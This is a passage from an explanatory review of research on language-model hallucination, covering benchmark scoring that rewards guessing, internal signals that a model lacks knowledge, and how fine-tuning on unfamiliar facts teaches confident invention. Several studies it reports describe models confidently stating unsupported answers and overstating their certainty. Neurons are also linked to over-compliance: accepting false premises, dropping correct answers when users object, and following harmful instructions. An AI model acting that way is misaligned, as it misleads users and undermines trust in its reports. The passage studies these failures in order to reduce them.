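| The 70 likeliest to be right | 56 | 14 | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| The 40 likeliest to be right | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

Each policy scores highest under only one of the rules. If the test doesn't state its penalty, developers have to choose a policy in advance, and the ranking partly reflects who happened to choose the one that suits the test.

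Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding the rule to each question. The added text tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" scores zero. The later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, vol. 653, p. 1047), calls tests that state their penalties "open-rubric" evaluations. A model that adapts to the stated rule could score 59, 42 and 32 in the invented test, so a single model can be best at every threshold. The exact thresholds then matter less, and the preprint suggests that they could be random.

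An open rubric also lets testers check how well a model judges its own chance of being right without asking it for percentages. They can ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the model answers fewer of them, and gets a larger share of those right, as the threshold rises. In the ideal case, which the preprint calls behavioural calibration, the model answers exactly when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold.

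*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the *Nature* article's code, describes an experiment like this. Four leading models answer all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining. The code grades the answers with SimpleQA's own grading prompt and uses resampling to estimate whether differences could be due to chance. Because the instruction changes while the model stays the same, this experiment, unlike the comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, can separate a model's readiness to answer from its knowledge.

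The other half of the proposal is to add these rules to the established tests. Specialised hallucination tests already exist, but few people use them to choose a model. Kalai and colleagues quote Stanford's *2025 AI Index* as saying that such benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

### Current models when errors cost points

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, has penalised errors since it began in November 2025. Models take it without search or other tools. Jackson and colleagues instruct each model to answer only if it is confident, and tell it that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The instruction, as they describe it, gives no numerical threshold, so this is only partly an open rubric. A model's score is the percentage of all questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and declined and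 partly correct answers count as zero. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a right one adds, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5.

Only three of the 36 models in the first results scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth, with a score of zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. It answered 36 per cent of all questions correctly, so it must have answered about 31 per cent wrongly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, but Grok 4 answered about 39 per cent of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49 per cent. A ranking by accuracy would not show the resulting gap of about ten points between their penalised scores.

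These error rates are a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, because the test was meant to be hard. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They also tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the test difficult.

Even when a test penalises wrong answers, a model can rank first through knowledge alone. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place with a score of 13, mainly because its accuracy was 14 points above that of Grok 4. Those figures imply that it answered roughly 40 per cent of all questions wrongly. By April 2026, on the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57 per cent of all questions answered correctly. But Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate,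 with wrong answers making up 17 per cent of the responses that were not correct.

The company replaced that version in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. In early November, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones, and the fourth row excludes partly correct answers.

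| | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right, as a share of all questions | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers attempted | about 7% | about 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of responses that were not right | 11% | about 69% |

The best score has risen from 4.8 to 54 in a year. The new version can't explain the rise, because removing easy questions lowered most models' scores. Leaked answers don't seem to explain it either, since 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the questions Artificial Analysis publishes than on those it keeps private.

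But the table also shows that the leading models still guess. When Fable doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. It is wrong much less often than GPT-5 was a year earlier, mainly because it answers more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has improved instead by declining or only partially answering more than a third of the questions.

Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate, with wrong answers making up only 4 per cent of the responses that were not correct. It must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, because otherwise its net score would have put it in the top three. A ranking by hallucination rate alone would reward this failing, which is the opposite of o4-mini's.

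A general ranking now also gives models some credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15 per cent of the company's main Intelligence Index, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would therefore gain from answering when its confidence is above about 58 per cent. A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer would set a similar threshold, but the index's threshold depends on the model's other answers, because each extra right answer reduces the number of questions used to calculate the hallucination rate and so raises the rate. With Fable's results, this effect is large enough that replacing an abstention with a right answer would leave the index almost unchanged.

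This is a modest version of what Kalai and colleagues asked for. A revised version of Humanity's Last Exam makes up another 10 per cent of the index and still gives no credit for "I don't know". Outside the index, the company also runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. That rule discourages a model from adding an invented case to a good document, but it doesn't encourage the model to decline a task, because handing in nothing would also score zero.

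### How much the scoring explains

The argument is weakest where it connects test scores to training. A benchmark score doesn't adjust a model's weights, and OpenAI concedes in its announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proof describes the best way to take a test, but a model will adopt that policy only if its development favours it. Developers may choose training methods and model versions that score well, which would be enough to favour guessing. The connection is more direct when reinforcement learning rewards answers by the same right-or-wrong rule.

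Some evidence suggests that developers can resist the pressure. When nearly all prominent tests still gave no credit for abstaining, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA and was slightly less accurate than its predecessor. Grok 4 and GPT-5 also behaved quite differently, although their developers faced the same rankings.

All but one of the models in the first AA-Omniscience results attempted at least 65 per cent of the questions, and the exception attempted 42 per cent, although all were instructed to answer only if confident. One would expect this if years of accuracy tests had favoured guessing, but also if the models couldn't tell which of their answers were unreliable. Separating the two explanations would require training otherwise identical models and selecting them by different scoring rules. The incentive argument gives a good reason to change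 the tests, but the 2025 paper offers no such experiment to show how much hallucination the old ones cause.

A second objection is that no single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues accept this. They say that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error is likely to do, but that this depends on the problem, the application and the people using it. The choice can decide which model is best. On the figures above, Fable beats Gemini 4 Carbon if a wrong answer costs less than about half of what a right one is worth, as it might for someone compiling a list of leads to check. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. (Neither model was responding to a penalty of 3, and Fable might abstain more often if the instructions stated one.)

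Scoring every error alike is also crude, because getting the year of a treaty wrong by one loses the same point as naming the wrong drug. Kalai and colleagues call their own division of answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", though they think it is better than a division into only right and wrong.

Users may also prefer an attempt to a refusal. Someone trying to remember the title of a novel can check a guess in seconds, while "I don't know" gives them nothing to check. WildBench's low marks for unhelpful replies may partly reflect what people want from a chatbot. An open rubric can allow for this by setting the threshold to zero, so that the model gives its best guess. A model also has more options in conversation than in a test. It can give its best guess and say how unsure it is, ask a question, or leave out the doubtful detail. If a model asked for Kalai's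 birthday answered "sometime in autumn", that would be true and possibly useful, but a grader looking for an exact date would probably mark it no higher than a blank.

All these remedies assume that the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right. In the invented test, the model can follow the best policy at each penalty only if it knows which 40 questions it is nearly certain to get right and which 30 it has almost no chance of getting right. If it assigned the same confidence to all 100, its best choice under any penalty would be to answer all of them or none.

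## Whether a model registers that it does not know

A model can estimate its chance of being right, and an outside detector can flag its bad answers, only if something measurable about the model differs between questions it has grounds to answer and questions it doesn't. The difference might be in its activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text), the probabilities it gives to words, or its reply to a follow-up question. The difference must also be similar on new questions, because a signal that must be relearned for every subject helps only where the answers are already known.

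A model can have an internal signal that it is guessing without using or reporting it. Suppose that when DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as Kalai's birthday, an engineer could have told from its activations that it was guessing. The model would then have had the signal but named a date anyway, and it might still have answered yes if asked whether it was sure. A model that learned to put "I'm not certain" before every answer wouldn't be reporting the signal either, because it would add those words whether or not it was guessing.

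Most experiments sort answers only into right and wrong, so strictly speaking they look for a signal of error.

### Asking the model

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic's base models of the time, the largest with 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probability that the largest models gave each option matched how often it was right. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. The largest model was much better at ranking the answers on offer than at rejecting them all, and it chose "none of the above" too rarely.

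"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" uses a measure called P(True) for open questions. The model writes an answer, then sees the question again with that answer as a proposal and has to choose between "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were near 50 per cent and gave little indication of whether the answer was right. With examples, the scores became reasonably calibrated, and larger models were better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped on short answers, though less on long ones.

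P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is an estimate the model makes before it writes an answer. To train the model to make this estimate, Kadavath and colleagues had it answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training set. They then added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole network to predict the label from the question alone.

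The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter version. A question counts as known if more than half of the model's answers to it were right.

| Tested on | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

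Neither training set contained the school maths problems, so only the last row tests the broader training on a new subject. The added variety raised that score, but it was still well below the scores for subjects in the training set.

Calibration carried over less well than ranking. The trivia-trained version was mostly underconfident on new subjects and gave low scores to nearly every story. After the broader training, it became overconfident on school maths instead. A model that answered only when P(IK) was above 0.5 would therefore decline too many questions in one subject and too few in another, even where the ranking was good.

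P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what this model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different pretraining text. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the trivia questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's P(IK) was therefore higher on the questions that only it got right, but only by about 6 percentage points. An estimate of general difficulty is still useful for deciding when to abstain, but it would be a poor guide to whether a model knows a fact that was in its pretraining text and not in another model's.

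The label can count lucky guesses as knowledge, a flaw that Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with pointing out. If a model were asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picked at random, it would be right about three-quarters of the time, and in P(IK) training it would be labelled as mostly "knowing" the answer.

### Features for familiar names

Researchers can also look for the signal inside the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

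"Do I Know This Entity?" (Ferrando et al., 2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and it discarded the rest. Across all four categories, some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features responded to an invented player, "Wilson Brown", and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

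To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers changed their strength in the chat version and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-weight model refuse almost every question. It also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The added signal was large, about twice the size of the activations it was added to, although random features strengthened by the same amount served as a control. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

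The features were already present in the base model, before any training to refuse. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a familiarity signal, which later training connects to refusal. The signal works partly through attention. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made later parts of the network, including those that retrieve facts about a name, attend less to the name.

When Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-weight model if it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know. Strengthening the known-name feature moved the answer a little further towards "yes". So this model had the signal, and the signal influenced its refusals to some extent, but its direct answers about its own knowledge were unreliable.

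Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and so determine whether the model answers or responds that it does not know. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined by default, but signals of a known name overrode this, sometimes wrongly. The model declined to answer a question about an invented person until the researchers injected those signals.

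This account suggests how a model could guess on a question it should decline, because it can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact requested. Kalai's name is on many published papers, so a model may well recognise it and suppress the refusal, although it has never learned his birthday. Nobody has traced that case in DeepSeek-V3, but Lindsey and colleagues find that "misfires" of the circuit can cause hallucinations.

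A signal closer to the question itself would help more. In an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion weights, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that helps predict wrong answers and also responds to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". Among questions the model did not refuse, the feature's strength just before the answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, so the model gave some wrong answers while an internal sign of uncertainty was present.

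Models may be able to report their internal states more accurately than they do now. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers injected the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. In some conditions, models detected the injection and named the concept correctly. An internal state can therefore sometimes lead to an accurate report, but a strong artificial signal for a concept should be easier to report than the faint one that accompanies a guess.

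### How far probes carry over

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict whether an answer is right. With it, they can read the signal even if the model neither uses nor reports it, but training the probe requires answers already marked right or wrong.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons (the network's processing units) that could predict whether an answer was wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the answer, then trained a classifier that gives most neurons zero weight. In six models, the classifier kept between about 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

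These probes, built on selected neurons, were trained on general trivia. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe correctly classified 83.6 per cent of answers to new trivia questions, 72.0 per cent of answers to biomedical questions, and 95.9 per cent of answers to questions about invented things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored only 43.1 per cent on invented things, while a probe built on the same number of random neurons scored 50.6 per cent. In one Mistral model, random neurons scored 80.9 per cent on invented things, so a high score on those questions doesn't always show that the selected neurons are more informative than random ones.

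Gao and colleagues then scaled the activity of the selected neurons up and down. Increasing it generally made models more likely to accept false premises, believe misleading text in the prompt, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a general tendency to give users what they ask for. If so, these probes may partly detect a readiness to answer, which correlates with guessing but doesn't show what the model knows.

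In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B with a stricter rule for labelling answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions the model got right all ten times or never. The table shows the AUROC of a probe trained on one set of questions and tested on another.

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on biomedicine | Tested on web questions |
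|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| Biomedicine | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Web questions | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

Every probe ranked answers better than chance on every set. But the biomedical probe, which was nearly perfect on its own subject, was the worst on the others, so a high score in one subject is a poor guide to how widely a probe works. These scores probably also overstate how well the probes work, because they exclude the questions that the model sometimes gets right, which are the hardest cases.

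The cut-offs transferred poorly, as they did with P(IK). Cavus and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers that a probe accepts and the share of wrong answers that it flags. At its own cut-off, the biomedical probe scored 0.50 on both of the other sets, no better than chance. Using it for trivia would require a new cut-off, chosen using trivia answers already marked right or wrong.

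The selected neurons weren't unique either. Across the three sets, 19 of the 22 were strongly correlated with neurons the method had left out, and rerunning the selection on resampled data often produced a different list. Silencing the selected neurons reduced accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while silencing random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2 per cent. This small effect gives no reason to think that removing the selected neurons would make a model more truthful.

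### Recall or truth

A probe may detect something other than what its builders intended. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that internal states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not its answer is true. Suppose a model that has stored nothing about Brenda Johnston completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Its guess depends little on her name. If it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a real and strong association between him and the city, the same one that lets it say correctly that he studied there.

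To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 unfinished sentences about facts from Wikidata, a public database. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the predicted next word changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

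The best probe, based on a design by Orgad and colleagues, read the activations at the last token before the answer. In Llama, it separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. The figures for Mistral were 0.92 and 0.63. The probability that Llama gave its own answer had an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49, about chance, for associated ones.

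Fine-tuning Llama to refuse showed the same divide. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, with 1,000 correct answers left unchanged, it refused 82 per cent of new unassociated errors. A version trained on associated errors refused only 33 per cent of new associated errors. Training can make a model use a signal it already has, but there was much less signal to use for associated errors.

Some of this contrast follows from the method. Cheang and colleagues defined unassociated errors by their weak dependence on the subject's name, so a probe that uses the flow of information from the name was bound to do well on them. The result is more convincing because they found the same pattern in parts of the network they hadn't used to assign the labels. An AUROC of 0.69 also means that associated errors can be detected better than chance, but not reliably. Both models are small by current standards.

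How much this matters depends on how common associated errors are. They were rare for obscure subjects. For the most popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, 52 per cent of Llama's answers were correct, 14 per cent were associated errors and 34 per cent were unassociated errors. Even for these subjects, a signal of recall would apply to the unassociated errors, which were about seven in ten of all errors.

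A recall signal is also better suited to detecting unsupported answers than to judging truth. A model that names a city for Brenda Johnston has no grounds for its answer, and the probes detect such cases well. The answer "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace is harder to classify. The model has good grounds for connecting Obama with the city but none for saying that he was born there, and its activations hardly separate the two.

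Models also make errors when they can supply the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the time. Many of these errors persisted even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so checking whether it knew each fact would not have caught them. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcuts learned from frequent associations. However, their theory assumes that the final fact doesn't affect which scientist the model favours, so it can't explain why models overlook that fact.

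Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, go further and treat some hallucinations as failures to retrieve knowledge that the model demonstrably has. They sampled ten base models, drawing 150 answers to each of 200 questions about recurring events, and studied the questions that a model answered correctly several times but not always. A few right answers out of 150 are weak evidence of knowledge, though, because a model choosing at random among ten plausible host cities would be right about 15 times. They also found that right answers were closer to each other in meaning than wrong ones were, which is relevant to detecting hallucinations by repeated sampling, the idea behind semantic entropy.

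### When the prompt lacks the information

A dog owner might ask for a dose of prednisone without giving the dog's weight. Every name in the question is familiar, so a familiarity signal would, if anything, favour answering. The model needs a signal of whether the prompt contains enough information to answer the question.

Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence that a model registers whether it has the information to answer. They trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, their largest model gave a P(IK) of 18 per cent. This rose to 78 per cent when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained P(IK) only on questions without added text. Relevant articles also raised the average score across trivia questions,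 and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find. On school maths problems, hints taken from other problems lowered the score. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than good hints, but still partly fooled the model.

These results give some support to the common reply that a model with a search engine doesn't need to detect gaps in its own knowledge. But search might find a birthday and not the dog's weight, and the model still has to judge whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question, which Joren and colleagues call "sufficient context".

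A page about Kalai's research is relevant to a question about his birthday but insufficient to answer it. This is probably the hardest case for a model with search, because the page is about the right person and may contain other dates. The rodeo article contained the answer, and the irrelevant hints belonged to different problems, so neither shows how P(IK) changes when the model is given a page on the right subject that lacks the fact.

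Sufficiency has one advantage over truth as a training target, because a person can judge whether a passage settles a question without already knowing the answer. But a sufficient passage can be false. If a web page in the prompt gives the wrong date for Kalai's birthday and the model repeats it, even a perfect signal of sufficiency would not flag the error. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that accepting misleading text is connected with guessing, since turning up the same neurons generally made models more likely to accept such text.

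A prompt that contains enough information doesn't guarantee a right answer either. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which one option is tempting but violates a constraint stated or implied in the prompt. One might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash two streets away. With search switched off, Gemini got 3.6 per cent of them wrong, GPT 8.8 per cent, Claude 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek 36.4 per cent. The questions didn't require looking anything up, so no search result would have prevented these errors. They were designed to mislead, however, so the results don't show how often the models err in ordinary use.

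## What supervised fine-tuning teaches about truthfulness

In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example answers. Developers can include examples that say "I don't know" to teach it to admit ignorance, but it is hard to match the examples to what the model knows. In a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, John Schulman explained that an example with a correct answer can teach a model to make things up if the model doesn't know the answer, and that an example saying "I don't know" can teach it to withhold things it knows.

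### Schulman's argument

According to The Decoder's report of the lecture, Schulman said that a pretrained network contains something like a knowledge graph, a web of items joined by relations, in which "genre" might join "Star Wars" to "sci-fi". Some of these links are firmer than others. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to turn the links into answers. If the fine-tuning examples include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", the model learns to state, when asked, a fact it already has from the pretraining text.

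The person who writes the answers knows different things from the model and usually doesn't know what the model has stored. Suppose an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and correctly answers "Solo", but the pretraining text never mentioned the film. The example then trains the model to give a confident title when it has no record of the film. The model can learn from this to answer other questions with a title whether or not it has one stored.

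The model can also learn to withhold a fact it has stored, if the person writing the training answer doesn't know that fact and writes "I don't know". Goldberg (2023) restates Schulman's argument in writing in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and applies it to open models that developers train on ChatGPT's answers. The open model probably knows different facts from ChatGPT, so it learns to invent answers where ChatGPT knew more and may learn to abstain where ChatGPT knew less. Schulman predicted that small models trained this way would hallucinate more often.

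Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already put the point in a more general form. If the writer has information *h* that the model lacks, the best the model can do is match the overall distribution of the writer's answers *x*:

P(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*)

Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing *h* and then answering as if the guess were known to be right. For the dog owner who leaves out the dog's weight, suppose the example answers came from vets who had seen the dogs, half of which weighed 10 kg and half 30 kg. At 5 mg per kilogram, the vets prescribed 50 mg half the time and 150 mg the other half. A model that imitates them perfectly will do the same for a dog nobody has weighed, in the same confident tone. So the argument covers information missing from the prompt as well as facts missing from memory. Gao thought the worst part was that the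 answer gives no sign that it is a guess.

Goldberg spells out a step the argument depends on. When the model doesn't know the answer to a training question, it may simply memorise the question and answer, which he considers harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. A reader of his post objected that if fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, it may just add "Solo" to what the model has stored, as pretraining would have done. Another pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, models with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than the base models. That result is compatible with the argument, since fine-tuning could reduce hallucination overall even if the unfamiliar examples in it increased it. The first objection is more serious, and answering it requires an experiment.

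### Teaching a model facts it didn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used questions built from Wikidata facts, such as "Where is Paris located?", and first tested which ones the base model could already answer. They gave the model ten prompts for each question, each with a different set of worked examples. For each prompt, they generated one answer by choosing the most likely token at each step and 16 more by random sampling, for a total of 170 answers per question.

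They called a fact Unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36 per cent of the questions. They sorted the rest into three groups: HighlyKnown (24 per cent), if the most likely answer was right every time; MaybeKnown (23 per cent), if it was right some of the time; and WeaklyKnown (17 per cent), if only randomly sampled answers were ever right.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They trained one version of the model on each set until accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, which took 5 to 10 passes through the data. They trained another for 50 passes, by which time it reproduced every training answer. None of the test questions appeared in training, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

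The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. When training stopped early, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones, and deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference to its test accuracy. With 50 passes, they did clear damage. Across all the training runs, a simple formula described test accuracy (in per cent) quite well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

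Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and *U* is the same for Unknown facts. If the training set is half known and half Unknown, and the model has already learned the known half, learning the Unknown half as well should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the half-and-half run, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0 per cent at the early stop to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes.

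Training on one kind of fact at a time gave more dramatic results. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Trained only on | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, early stop | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
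| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over Unknown facts, the model missed more than 40% of the questions that the base model had reliably answered. Long training alone can't explain this, because 50 passes over HighlyKnown facts did almost no harm. The best training set was MaybeKnown facts, which suggests that fine-tuning helps a model most when it practices facts it can only sometimes recall.

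These results resolve the objection about memorising. The model did eventually memorise the new facts, and doing so made it worse at recalling facts it already knew. But this finding differs slightly from Schulman's claim. Apart from one variant with "I don't know" labels, the models answered every question, so the experiment couldn't show whether they became more likely to answer when they should decline.

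Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned a general behaviour of answering without grounds. Their best evidence is that the harm spread to seven kinds of question absent from training. For example, learning where a place is located could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. The effect on these seven kinds of question was smaller, with a coefficient of 3.0 in the formula instead of 8.3.

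A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sun et al., 2025), offers another explanation. It reports that once a model has learned a new fact, the answer becomes much more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that had just learned "Solo" might then give that title when asked about other films. This would damage its recall of known facts even if the model had no general habit of guessing. The two explanations are compatible, and the accuracy figures alone can't distinguish between them.

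*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied the whole process of turning a base model into an assistant, which is closer to what developers do, and also found that training on new knowledge or unfamiliar text can encourage hallucination. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers written either by a pretrained model or by a version of it that could look things up. The looked-up answers made the fine-tuned model less factual, presumably because they contained facts the model hadn't learned. Gekhman and colleagues add that Meta took this into account for Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

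The numbers from these experiments are now dated. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model from 2023 on short questions, with no other tasks mixed in. They also found two easy ways to avoid most of the harm, stopping training early or removing the Unknown examples. Stopping early may work less well for a chatbot, because its fine-tuning covers many tasks and performance on each may peak at a different time.

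### What a model says when it has nothing to go on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to testing Schulman's own claim. They asked what a model learns from an example whose answer it can't work out. The model can still reduce its training loss by learning what sort of answer such questions get. The best it can do without using the question at all is a "blind guess", which in supervised fine-tuning means reproducing the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. For instance, the blind guess is a date if those examples are all questions about strangers' birthdays answered with dates, and "I don't know" if that is the answer given in all of them.

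Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this blind guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar. They tested this on Llama 2 7B, first with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. They fine-tuned one model on data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and another on data in which half of those answers were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, each model's choices approached the mix of letters given for unfamiliar questions in its training data.

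They then turned to trivia questions, and measured how unfamiliar each one was by counting the base model's wrong answers in 12 attempts. They fine-tuned three models:

- One learned the correct answer to every question, and gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- One learned the correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. It increasingly said "I don't know" as familiarity fell.
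- One had just as many "I don't know" examples, but on questions picked at random. How often it said "I don't know" had nothing to do with how familiar the question was.

The third model shows why adding examples of modesty to the training set isn't enough. These examples teach a model to decline at the right moments only if they are paired with questions that model can't answer. The first model behaved as Schulman predicted, even though every answer it learned from was true.

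The same thing happens in longer answers. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on summaries of films and books, its summaries of unfamiliar titles were about as detailed as those of familiar ones, but more of the details were false. It described *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, as the story of a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy.

The account is clearest for questions about which a model knows nothing. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that many real questions are partly familiar to a model, and that they have no detailed account of how it responds to such questions.

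### Labels fitted to the model

According to The Decoder, Schulman wanted fine-tuning examples in which the answer expresses uncertainty, challenges a premise or admits a mistake, and left it to reinforcement learning to teach the model when to do so. But developers can partly teach the model when to do so through supervised fine-tuning, if they first test what it knows.

In one procedure, the developer asks the base model each training question ten times and checks the answers against a key. If most are right, the developer keeps the correct answer as the training example. Otherwise, the example becomes "I don't know". The counts in this table are invented.

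| Question | Right answers in ten | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| What is the genre of Star Wars? | 10 | "Sci-fi" |
| What does sotorasib target? | 6 | "KRAS G12C" |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | 4 | "I don't know" |
| What was the spin-off film about Han Solo called? | 0 | "I don't know" |

The training no longer teaches the model to invent film titles. Another model trained on text about the film would get a different label for the same question, so the labels are valid only for the model they were made for.

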